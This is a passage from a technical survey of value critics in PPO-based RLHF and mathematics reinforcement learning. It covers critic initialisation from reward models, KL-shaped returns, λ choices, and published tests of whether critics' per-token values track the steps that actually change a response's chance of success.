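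Later studies limit how far the result extends. Wei and colleagues agree that relying heavily on the critic can hurt. In their mathematics runs, GRPO outperformed the most critic-dependent version of PPO once batches reached 1,024 responses, but only matched versions that relied on the critic less. On long terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pan and colleagues found an even clearer split between tasks. PPO solved 31% of Sokoban puzzles to GRPO's 16%, and completed 25% of tasks in a simulated online shop to GRPO's 14%, but the two were almost equal on mathematics problems.

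All of those tasks had verifiable rewards, so they don't retest *Back to Basics*, which used preference data. Huang and colleagues did compare PPO and GRPO on preference data, and on Arena-Hard PPO won with Llama but lost with Mistral. *Back to Basics* is best read as a finding about short, single replies, where critics of the time didn't help enough to justify training them.

Even if critic-free training had done better in every comparison, that would show only that training didn't need a critic. At λ = 1, a perfect critic and RLOO's average reward over other replies to the same prompt give the policy the same update on average. A developer could replace the critic with RLOO's average and get much the same policy, but would lose the critic's value estimates at every point after the prompt.

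A critic can harm training and still be informative. If a critic's values were always exactly three times the true ones, its explained variance would be negative, so by Pan and colleagues' test the developer should ignore it. But it would rank every prefix correctly, and its largest jumps would fall on the right tokens.

Real critics could also be useful outside training. Liu and colleagues' critic-guided search improved the text more than training the policy for longer with PPO did.

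### Where the two views part

How much interpretability lost with the critic depends on four questions:

1. What did the critic learn from? A critic that started as a copy of the reward model and learned to predict KL penalties as well as scores may mostly reflect those sources.
2. How accurate were its estimates at individual tokens? Searching for large jumps in value is useful only if the jumps are in the right places.
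3. Did it describe the policy's goal? Even a perfect forecast of reward might reveal only what the developers chose to reward, or how good the policy was at earning it.
4. What can replace it, and at what cost? The candidates include probes, comparisons between the policy's and the reference model's token probabilities, and sampled continuations.

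## What the critic was trained on: reward-model weights and KL-shaped returns

The information in a critic depends on its starting weights and the returns it learns to predict. In early RLHF work, those weights usually came from the reward model. If training changed them only a little, examining the critic would mostly have meant examining the reward model at points in the text where nobody had trained it to give a score.

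### Starting from the reward model

Later work followed the approach in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the fine-tuned language model, and the critic started as a copy of the finished reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network because, in a shared one, the critic's early updates could destroy part of what the policy had already learned. In their comparison, separate networks produced higher reward than a shared one. They did not test other starting weights for the critic besides the reward model's, so their experiment supports using a separate network but doesn't show whether copying the reward model's weights into it helped.

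Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that follow users' instructions. Their policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters, but all three sizes used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter critic initialized from it. They chose the smaller reward model partly because of the critic. The 175-billion-parameter reward models they tried could sometimes predict preferences better, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and a critic that large would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

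The critic that predicted the largest policy's future rewards was about 29 times smaller than the policy itself. It could learn how well the policy's replies usually scored, but it probably could not foresee everything a model of that size might do next. This limits how much it could contain about the policy's aims.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested the critic's starting point most directly, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They thought a reward model was an imperfect choice because it judges whole responses, while a critic has to judge every step. Using 7-billion-parameter models, they tried starting the critic from the fine-tuned language model instead, with a random final layer. They also tried training the critic alone until its prediction error was close to zero before letting the policy change. Reward-model weights and fine-tuned weights led to similar results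 in the end. Training the critic first made the early stages more stable, and they recommended it, although their final recipe still started from reward-model weights.

This suggests that the starting weights matter more early in the critic's training than at the end. However, the evidence comes from measurements of the policy during training, such as its reward and its drift from the reference model, not from measurements of the critic's values.

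*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a clearer benefit from copying reward-model weights into the critic, in runs with verifiable rewards. Starting the critic from a general reward model gave the best score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and higher average scores. However, checking the answers worked better as a reward than using the reward model's scores. A critic that starts from a reward model might therefore contain features that detect politeness, say, even if the policy's reward didn't depend on it. A researcher who found those features would be wrong to conclude that the run had rewarded politeness.

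In ordinary RLHF, any flaws in the reward model reach the critic through both its starting weights and the scores it learns to predict. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that their English reward model gave low scores to honest admissions of a lack of information. In one case, it scored an inaccurate description of an Iraqi dish above a request for more details from the user.

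A good critic trained on such scores should lower its estimate as soon as a reply begins to admit ignorance. A developer would want to know that, but both teams found these problems without a critic, by giving the reward model pairs of replies to score.

### Outputs in the middle of a reply

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation experiment with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and documented more than 20 implementation details. One is that the reward model outputs a number at every token, but training uses only the number at the end-of-sequence token as the score and has no target for the outputs at other tokens.

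Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues printed the reward model's outputs for the opening and closing tokens of one summary, which begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?". The output was −4.87 at the first token and −7.04 at "for". Near the end it rose from −3.93 at "me" to −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token, where the output is the only one that is a score. They saw the same pattern for every policy and reward model they examined, with the earlier outputs almost always negative.

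A critic copied from this reward model initially produces the same outputs. They rise by about 2 at "alone" and again at the question mark, probably because the text is starting to look finished. If the outputs were read as values, these rises would suggest that the policy had just made two excellent choices.

Training then moves the critic's outputs towards the returns. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the critic at that stage as "effectively acting as a per-token RM" (reward model). This captures an important change, because the outputs before the end of the reply now have a meaning, but the description is loose. A per-token reward model would rate only the text so far, whereas the critic's output depends on how this policy will finish the reply.

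The change from one kind of output to the other could be quick. With their settings, moving a prediction by more than 0.2 on any one batch does not lower the critic's loss further. A prediction that started at −5 and should be 2 would therefore need roughly 35 batches, out of nearly 2,000 in a full run. For short summaries, the copied outputs may distort only the earliest saved critics. But this estimate assumes that the critic's training targets are correct, and early in training they often are not.

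### Targets that contain the critic's own predictions

The simple account of critic training, in which the critic learns from the return that a reply actually received, is exact only at λ = 1. PPO normally uses the same λ for the critic's targets as for the policy's advantages. The target for a prefix is then

target = (1 − λ) × [G₁ + λG₂ + λ²G₃ + … + λᵈ⁻¹G_d] + λᵈ × G

Here Gₙ is the reward on the next n tokens plus the critic's own prediction after them, and G is the full return that the reply went on to receive. The exponent d is the distance from the next token to the closing one. The final score appears directly only in G, so its direct weight in the target is λᵈ:

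| Distance to the closing token | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 52 tokens | 7% | 59% | 100% |
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.004% | 100% |

Both summarisation projects used λ = 0.95. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues allowed up to 53 tokens per summary, so at the start of the longest summaries the real score had a direct weight of only 7% in the critic's training target. Apart from the KL penalties along the way, the rest of the target came from the critic's own predictions for later prefixes.

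The score can still reach the start of a reply indirectly. The critic learns fairly quickly near the end, where the direct weight is high. Its improved predictions there enter the targets for slightly earlier prefixes, and this repeats back to the prompt. If the policy stopped changing and training continued long enough, the values could in principle become correct everywhere. In a real run the policy keeps changing, so information about its behaviour reaches the early prefixes late, after passing through many other predictions that may be wrong.

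When the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, its first predictions are the reward model's outputs on unfinished text, which the reward model wasn't trained to score. A low λ makes this problem worse because it gives those predictions more weight in the critic's early training targets.

### How copied weights shortened long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The model wrote out a long chain of thought (CoT) before answering. It earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no KL penalty. When they used a critic copied from a reward model and set λ to 0.95, the policy's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

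The reward was unlikely to have caused this, because the program that assigned it checked only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore plotted the advantages by position and found that earlier tokens tended to have higher advantages.

They trace this to the reward model's training, which covers only the end-of-sequence token, so the model tends to give lower outputs to less complete text. The copied critic's values therefore climb as a response gets longer, regardless of its quality. A rise in value increases a token's advantage, so nearly every token looks better than it is. GAE also adds a share of later rises to each token's advantage, and early tokens have more rises after them.

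Suppose the copied values rise by 0.01 at every token. At λ = 0.95, a token with hundreds more to come gets an undeserved bonus of about 0.20 (0.01 + 0.0095 + 0.0090 + ...), while a token with only ten such rises left gets about 0.08. Many PPO implementations then subtract the average advantage, which would turn the smaller bonuses into penalties. This is probably how the bias discouraged the later parts of long responses, though Yuan and colleagues say only that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote less.

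Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes to PPO. Before the main training run, it freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on the full returns, so that the critic's values fit the policy from the start. During the run, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a slightly lower λ for the policy's advantages, so the critic always learns from the real outcome while the policy gets less noisy updates.

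The abstract of a method paper tends to give its best number, and here the text reports a rise on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%. The two figures come from different settings, however. The 5.6% is for ordinary PPO with a context of about 8,000 tokens, and the 49.0% is for VC-PPO with about 16,000. The comparison at 8,000 tokens is fairer:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO with a copied critic | 5.6% |
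| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The gain is still very large, and VC-PPO also beat GRPO in the longer setting, where GRPO reached 38.9%. It is less clear how much the critic's own λ contributed. Yuan and colleagues report the same 29.4% for a run that used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy. If that is the run in the table, removing the separate settings changed the policy's λ but not the critic's.

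During pretraining, the critic's prediction error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the fast phase mainly corrected the range of the critic's outputs, and that in the slow phase the critic began to learn which tokens were advantageous. In a shorter comparison, the policy reached 20.6% on AIME after 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps. With only three settings, some of the differences could be chance, but the gain from 50 to 100 steps fits their account. If that account is right, the critic got its token-level information from seeing which of the policy's own responses succeeded, and little of it from the reward model's weights.

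This doesn't contradict *Tulu 3*, which found that copying the reward model helped. Answers to grade-school problems are usually much shorter than competition solutions, so the bias has less room to build up. Yuan and colleagues also compared copied weights with and without pretraining, but did not test a different starting network.

Ordinary RLHF replies were probably short enough to avoid the worst of the problem. Anyone interpreting a saved critic still needs to know how it was initialized, which λ it used and how long it trained, because a steady rise in its values across a reply may be left over from the reward model.

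### A forecast of score and drift together

A critic that has lost every trace of its starting weights still predicts a mixture. In RLHF the value of a prefix s is

V(s) = E[final score | s] − β × E[sum of the remaining log-ratios | s]

The log-ratio of a token is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The second expectation is therefore the expected remaining drift from the reference model, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A single token can have a negative log-ratio, but the expected drift can't be negative, because averaging log-ratios over tokens sampled from the policy gives a KL divergence.

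Here are four invented prefixes at β = 0.05:

| Prefix | Scores of the replies that follow | Expected score | Drift to come | KL cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 3.0 | 3.0 | 10 nats | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | All 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 4.0 half the time, otherwise 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 4.0 in 80% of cases, otherwise 1.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The critic gives prefixes A and B the same value, 2.5, although someone looking for learned objectives would particularly want to tell them apart. After B, the policy continues just as the reference model would. After A, reinforcement learning has changed what the policy does, and it writes high-scoring text that is typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

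C and D differ only in how often the policy succeeds, so the 0.9 difference in their values reflects the policy's competence. The reward model would score any particular reply the same in both cases, and the policy might be aiming at the same thing.

The KL term can also make values rise when the expected score stays the same, because a penalty counts towards V only until the policy incurs it. If a reply has 10 nats of drift spread over 50 tokens, this raises the value by about 0.01 per token, or 0.5 in all. The advantage corrects for this by including the penalty on the token itself. In the poem example, the value rose by 0.30 at "wonderful", but the advantage was only 0.20 because the word incurred a penalty of 0.10. A developer searching a batch of replies for surprising tokens would do better to sort the tokens by advantage than by the rise in value.

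The KL term's effect depends on its coefficient, β, which varied widely. Ten nats of drift would reduce the return by 0.5 with the coefficient of 0.05 in Stiennon and colleagues' work, and by 0.2 with the 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues mention an Anthropic project with a coefficient of 0.001, which would make the reduction only 0.01.

The KL penalty became large in two failed runs by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues. Their 1-billion-parameter policies reached a drift of about 50 and 85 nats per summary, which at β = 0.05 gives penalties of about 2.5 and 4.25. Scores from reward models of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on validation data, so the penalties were about 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations of the score. At the prompt, a critic for either run would have had to predict a large penalty as well as a score.

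Both runs earned more total reward than the others, even after the penalties. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". An accurate critic would not have given this text a low value, because the reward model scored it highly. The total drift was a clearer warning, and developers could measure it without a critic.

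Other training settings affect what the critic predicts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave a summary a fixed score of −1 if it failed to end within the length limit. Suppose a summary would score 2.0 if finished, but has a 30% chance of running over. Its expected score is 0.7 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.1. The critic's predicted value would fall as the unfinished summary neared the limit, even if nothing in the content lowered the reward model's score. Zheng and colleagues rescaled the scores and clipped extreme ones. A critic trained on those scores could not distinguish a good reply from an outstanding one if both scored above the upper cut-off.

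Developers could have separated some of these ingredients by giving the critic one output for the expected score and another for the expected drift. Because expectations add, PPO could have combined the two outputs when it needed a value. Separate outputs would have distinguished A from B, but not B from C, since their expected scores are the same.

### What a perfect critic would reveal

A critic that gave exactly the right value at every prefix would reveal the reward almost directly at the end of a reply. If the policy is certain to write the closing token next, the value is the score minus the KL penalty on that token. The claim that reward and value training are informationally equivalent is closest to literally true at this point.

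If the policy might either stop or continue, we can still recover the score, but we need more than the critic. Write π(end) for the probability that the policy stops at prefix s, and KL(s) for the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token probabilities there. Then

π(end) × score = V(s) − Σ π(a) V(s, a) + β × KL(s)

The sum runs over every next token a except the closing one, and V(s, a) is the value after adding that token. Someone with the critic, the policy, the reference model and β could therefore calculate the score of any reply, as long as the policy has some chance of ending the reply at that point. This might be useful to an outside researcher who doesn't have the reward model, though a developer could simply run it.

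Partway through a reply, we can't tell from the value alone how the reply will continue, how it will score or how far it will drift from the reference model. With the policy and the reference model, we could sample continuations, measure their average drift, multiply it by β and add the result to the value to get the expected score.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied this kind of problem in general. They asked which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so that no amount of it could tell them apart. Their closest result concerns the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking a particular action a in state s. For a known policy, Q determines the expected reward of every action, because

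E[R(s, a)] = Q(s, a) − γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. We need the policy to calculate the last term. V contains less information than Q because it also averages over the next action. Doing the same calculation with V gives only the policy's average reward in each state. RLHF developers can recover more from V because they can compute the KL penalties themselves and know that the score comes at the end.

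Skalse and colleagues also show why a jump in value can be misleading. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the reply has ended. This lowers the value of every state by Φ(s) and leaves all the advantages unchanged. Skalse and colleagues assume a discount below 1, but the terms cancel in the same way without discounting if the reply ends.

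In the poem example, suppose the developer pays an extra 0.30 as soon as a reply contains praise, and takes 0.30 back when the reply ends:

| Token | Original reward | Original value before it | New reward | New value before it | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | −0.10 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| poem | −0.02 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| end of sequence | +1.00 | 0.85 | +0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 |

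The jump from 0.50 to 0.80 has disappeared because its size depended on when the developer gave the reward. With exact values, the advantages are the same, so PPO would make the same updates and train the same policy. Developers running ordinary RLHF know when the reward is given, so they wouldn't be misled in quite this way, but the example is another reason to read advantages rather than raw values.

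Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for certain idealised policies, the action probabilities narrow down the reward exactly as far as the advantages do. One such policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. RLHF's objective takes this form if we count the reference model's log-probabilities as part of the reward. The token probabilities of a fully optimised RLHF policy would therefore carry as much information about the reward as perfect advantages would. Policies in practice are not fully optimised, so a critic like the one in Liu and colleagues' search could still add information about the reward beyond what the policy's probabilities carry.

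Conversations create a further ambiguity, because what comes next depends on the user as well as the policy. Suppose that after a certain reply, users say thanks half the time and complain the other half. One reward function gives 1 for thanks and 0 for a complaint, and another gives 0.5 for either. The expected reward is 0.5 in both cases, so the two functions produce the same Q-values, critic and advantages, and a developer could not tell from even a perfect critic whether the training reward depended on the user's thanks. If users later say thanks 90% of the time, the expected reward rises to 0.9 under the first function but stays at 0.5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the environment's responses change, and that even perfect Q-values from training then place no limit on what the reward might be.

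## How accurate the per-token estimates were

Several groups have tested critics trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards to see whether their value estimates jump at the steps that change a response's chance of success. Standard PPO critics usually estimated that chance fairly well, but their estimates barely showed which steps had changed it.

### Checking a critic against sampled continuations

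The test compares the critic's value at a prefix with a Monte Carlo estimate, the average reward of many sampled continuations. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, both estimate the policy's success rate from that point. With K continuations and a true success rate p, the standard error of the Monte Carlo estimate is √(p(1 − p)/K). For 256 continuations, that is about 0.03 at p = 0.5 and less when p is near 0 or 1.

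*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with 256 continuations at each reasoning step (roughly a sentence or a line of working). The largest policy was DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The critic had favourable conditions. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, so it had no reward-model outputs to unlearn. It learned from real outcomes (λ = 1), and responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. The researchers had also searched widely for good PPO settings.

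A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the sampled value. The critic's accuracy rose gradually from a low level to about 65%. Sampling error explains little of the shortfall, since even at p = 0.5 it would put a perfect critic outside the margin only about 11% of the time. The critic also made large errors, giving high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded and low values to some from which it almost always did.

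The paper's own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average outcome of nine continuations sampled from each step. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the 256-sample value 70–90% of the time. Nine samples can be that accurate only if most prefixes almost always lead to success or almost always lead to failure, and those prefixes are probably easy for the critic too.

In a less demanding test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing, and it improved only slightly. VinePPO's nine-sample estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout, so the differences between the steps were large enough to detect.

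The critic's errors also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which are similar across attempts at the same problem, and couldn't generalise to the more varied steps that follow. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports the same pattern for another PPO critic. At the last position tested, that critic's mean squared error was about 0.15, or a typical error of nearly 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes such a critic's token-by-token values less useful, because the accurate ones are near the prompt and mostly reflect the prompt itself.

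### How a good fit can hide an empty signal

The VinePPO study's critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on another measure, explained variance, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as a sign that the critic was well trained. They compared its predictions with averages over many continuations, so the critic was not penalized for failing to predict chance differences between responses. The version of explained variance that Pan and colleagues used for Sokoban instead compares predictions with the returns of single responses.

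A critic can score well on either version without carrying any information about individual tokens, because much of the variance may lie between prompts. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic could distinguish the two kinds of problem, output 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly, and repeat that number at every token.

Half of the responses succeed overall, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The critic's mean squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so it explains 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 81% of that variance. When compared with the true values instead, the critic is exactly right at the prompt and explains 100% of the variance. That share falls as responses turn out well or badly, but never below 81%. However, the critic's value stays constant within each response, so a developer who searched for jumps would find none.

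Counting predictions within 0.05 has the same weakness, since a critic that knows only the prompt will often be close on very easy and very hard problems. Choosing among five next steps avoids this weakness because all five follow the same prefix, so a critic that knew only the prompt would have to guess. The VinePPO study's critic did little better than guessing. It may still have learned more than which problems were hard, but its high explained variance isn't evidence that it did.

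Li and colleagues, who found that PPO critics' values stay too flat within a response, trace the problem partly to the critic's loss. When the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, every token in a response has the same training target, G. For a response of T tokens whose predicted values average V̄, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(Vₜ − G)² = (V̄ − G)² + (1/T) Σ(Vₜ − V̄)²

The second part is the variance of the critic's values within the response, so for a given average, the loss on that response is lowest when all the values are equal. Suppose a correct response has three tokens and the critic predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its loss is 0.31. Predicting 0.5 for every token would have given a loss of 0.25, even if the policy's chance of answering correctly really rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

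With unlimited data, many responses would pass through the same prefix, and the prediction with the lowest average loss would still be the true value. But a prefix from the middle of a long response almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to learn its value from one outcome and from similar text. Neighbouring prefixes are also nearly identical, so training on every token repeats almost the same example many times. Li and colleagues found that flattening gets worse as the number of possible states grows, and they propose training the critic on only some positions in each response.

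### Whether the value moved in the right direction

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most precise test of a critic's jumps. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO and checked the critic at five points during training. Each time, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems. They estimated the true value at nine positions in every response, from 10% to 90% of the way through, using 128 continuations at each position. They then checked whether the critic's value rose and fell with the true value from one position to the next.

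The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. A coin would do as well. (The last figure is below 50%, which might mean that the critic's values tended to drift one way along a response whatever the policy wrote.)

In one response, the policy correctly reached sin²x = 0 but then claimed that the only solution is x = 0, overlooking the other multiples of π. This error lowered the chance of a correct final answer by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. In another response, a correct step in a counting problem raised that chance by 0.430, but the critic's value fell.

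Sampling noise could make a good critic look bad. With 128 continuations at each position, the difference between two sampled values has a standard error of up to 0.06, so the direction of a small change is partly luck. However, 60% of the non-zero differences exceeded one standard error at the first checkpoint and 67% at the last, compared with the roughly one third expected if the true values had never changed. Most of those larger differences were therefore probably real.

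The positions were also a tenth of a response apart, which could be hundreds of tokens. A critic might in principle track single tokens well and still miss the direction of change over longer stretches, but only if its small errors at each token added up, because the change over a stretch is the sum of the token-level changes.

Wang and colleagues then asked what a correct change in value looks like. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Write logit(V) for the log-odds of success, ln(V/(1 − V)). Then

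logit V(after the token) − logit V(before it) = ln [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

Here P(token | success) is how often the policy writes this token next in continuations that succeed, and P(token | failure) is how often it does so in continuations that fail. If "wonderful" raised the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.80, the odds rose from 1 to 4, so the policy must write "wonderful" next four times as often in continuations that succeed as in those that fail. A token that the policy was certain to write has a ratio of 1 and can't change the value, even if the answer depends on it.

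Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds this structure into the critic. At each token, the critic outputs a change in log-odds, and the sum of the changes so far gives the value. Training still uses only final outcomes. The identity holds for the true values, but nothing guarantees that the learned changes will match the true ratios.

To isolate the effect of the new design, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained both kinds of critic with the same loss. The standard critic got the direction right 50.70% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.3–52.1%) and the TPPO critic 52.71% (51.7–53.8%). When they left out differences smaller than one standard error, the figures were 51.14% and 53.94%. The TPPO critic was better than chance but still got the direction wrong almost half the time.

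Policies trained with the standard critic still improved substantially, even though the critic's movements were nearly uninformative. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 23.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 37.5% after PPO with that critic. It averaged 45.9% after TPPO, whose critic was slightly better.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence of token-level accuracy. At λ = 1 the advantage is the outcome minus the value, so any critic whose values stay strictly between 0 and 1 gives positive advantages throughout a correct response and negative advantages throughout an incorrect one. Part of the gain may come from TPPO's outputs staying in that range, since a standard critic's outputs can fall outside it.

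Counting how often the critic's estimate moved in the right direction gives a tiny change as much weight as a huge one, but a developer looking for surprises would read only the largest jumps. *Privy to the Foil* therefore also correlates the critic's step-to-step changes with the changes in value estimated from 256 continuations. For a standard PPO critic, the correlation was near zero. It should have been well above zero if the critic had tracked the large changes and missed only the small ones. For the paper's redesigned critic, πPPO, the correlation was about 0.2, so the true changes would account for only about 4% of the variance in the critic's changes.

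### Finding the few steps that matter

Large changes in value are rare, which makes them hard to find. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 responses to mathematics problems from each of several small Qwen3 models and sampled 50 continuations at every step. They called a step consequential if it caused a lasting change in value of more than 0.1. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off, under 2% of steps in the main test set were consequential.

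Their value, which differed slightly from a PPO critic's, was the probability that the policy would reach the same final answer as the original response, whether or not that answer was correct. It therefore measures what determined the policy's behaviour, which is arguably closer to what an interpretability researcher wants.

These steps are hard to find by reading the text. One response to a geometry problem mentions a possible error in the problem setup, and later a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but only the later one changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94%. An accurate critic would have identified the later remark as the important one.

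To test whether a trained network could find such steps, Du and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict the value at each step, then ranked the steps by the predicted change. A developer might run a similar search for large jumps with a PPO critic. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of the top 0.5% of steps chosen by the stronger critics were consequential, compared with 8–16% in correct responses. Picking steps at random would give about 2%.

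The sampled labels are noisy, so even a perfect critic would have scored below 100%. When Du and colleagues used half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half, they scored about 61% on wrong answers and 72% on correct ones. The critics' most confident choices on wrong answers were therefore about as good as the test could measure. Some of those choices may have been easy, because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the answer.

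This result best supports the view that critics offered a useful per-token signal, but these were not PPO critics. They learned from averages over 50 continuations, while a PPO critic learns from a single outcome, and their policy stayed fixed. On the other hand, they were trained on fewer than 200 different problems, so more data might have helped. A larger critic apparently would not have helped, since the 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as one with 27 billion.

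### What better critics achieved

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, also found that a critic's size made little difference to its accuracy. They trained critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a frozen policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, using ten random seeds for each size. Across more than 14,000 test prefixes, average error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds of the same size, so training the same critic twice on the same policy could produce noticeably different estimates.

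One proposed explanation for the difficulty is that a standard critic has to produce a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and some value functions provably need more sequential steps than that. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that the value functions for ordinary mathematics problems need more steps too. But such a limit would explain why making the critic larger didn't help. A possible remedy is to let the critic reason in writing before it gives a value.

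Shan and colleagues' generative critic reads the problem and the partial solution, writes a few hundred tokens of analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. They trained it to give scores close to the real outcomes. Its error was lower than the standard critic's at every size, fell as the model grew, and varied much less between seeds.

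At about 8 billion parameters, overall fit improved moderately, with mean squared error on new problems from the training distribution falling from 0.067 to 0.053. The error fell more on unfamiliar material, by 39% on a set of easier problems, 52% on AIME problems, and 49% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

Shan and colleagues also had each critic choose the best of several candidate segments, using 32 continuations per candidate to establish which was best:

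| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Unlike the critic in the VinePPO study, this study's standard critic clearly beat guessing. It learned to evaluate a fixed policy, and the segments averaged about 120 tokens, so each candidate gave it more text to judge. A standard critic can carry some local information under good conditions. But with four candidates, even the generative critic chose wrongly about half the time.

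When Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same hints about the policy and asked it for values, its mean squared error was 0.129, about twice that of the trained standard critic. GPT-5 could presumably judge the mathematics better than either critic, but it didn't know what this policy would do next. So even the standard critic had learned something about the policy that GPT-5 couldn't work out from the text. The hints mattered less than the training, since removing them raised the trained generative critic's error only from 0.051 to 0.058.

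A generative critic, however, produces one value per segment rather than per token, on an eleven-point scale, so its scores can't show a small change or which word in a segment caused a large one. Its written analysis may help a reader. In one example, the analysis included the policy's dismissal of a valid solution, and the score fell to the equivalent of 0.1, from 0.6 earlier in the response. Nobody has shown that the analysis reliably gives the real reason for the score.

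*Start Classifying* (2026) makes a smaller change. Its critic divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, predicts a probability for each, and uses the average over the bins as the value. Training spreads each target over neighbouring bins. The paper compares this categorical critic with a standard one on 7,680 prefixes from AIME problems, using 256 continuations per prefix.

The categorical critic reduced the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast, by 19.4% compared with the standard critic. It also reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over groups of similar predictions, by 18.4%. The largest improvement was on prefixes that were more likely to fail than succeed, where the Brier score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. On these prefixes, the standard critic greatly overestimated the chance of success and was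 less accurate than always predicting 0.5, which would score no worse than 0.25.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make the changes in a critic's value from token to token more informative. At λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the value, so we can recover the average values from the average advantages the paper reports. The standard critic's values averaged about 0.77 on correct responses and 0.60 on incorrect ones. The categorical critic was better calibrated, but its averages were closer together, at about 0.54 and 0.46. The paper doesn't test whether the critic's value changes at the right tokens.

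### The missing test for human preferences

These measurements all come from tasks with verifiable rewards, nearly all in mathematics. The policies mostly had 8 billion parameters or fewer, the responses were often thousands of tokens long, and the critics were mostly initialized from language models rather than preference reward models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a critic trained on human preferences, so the accuracy of classic RLHF critics remains an open question.

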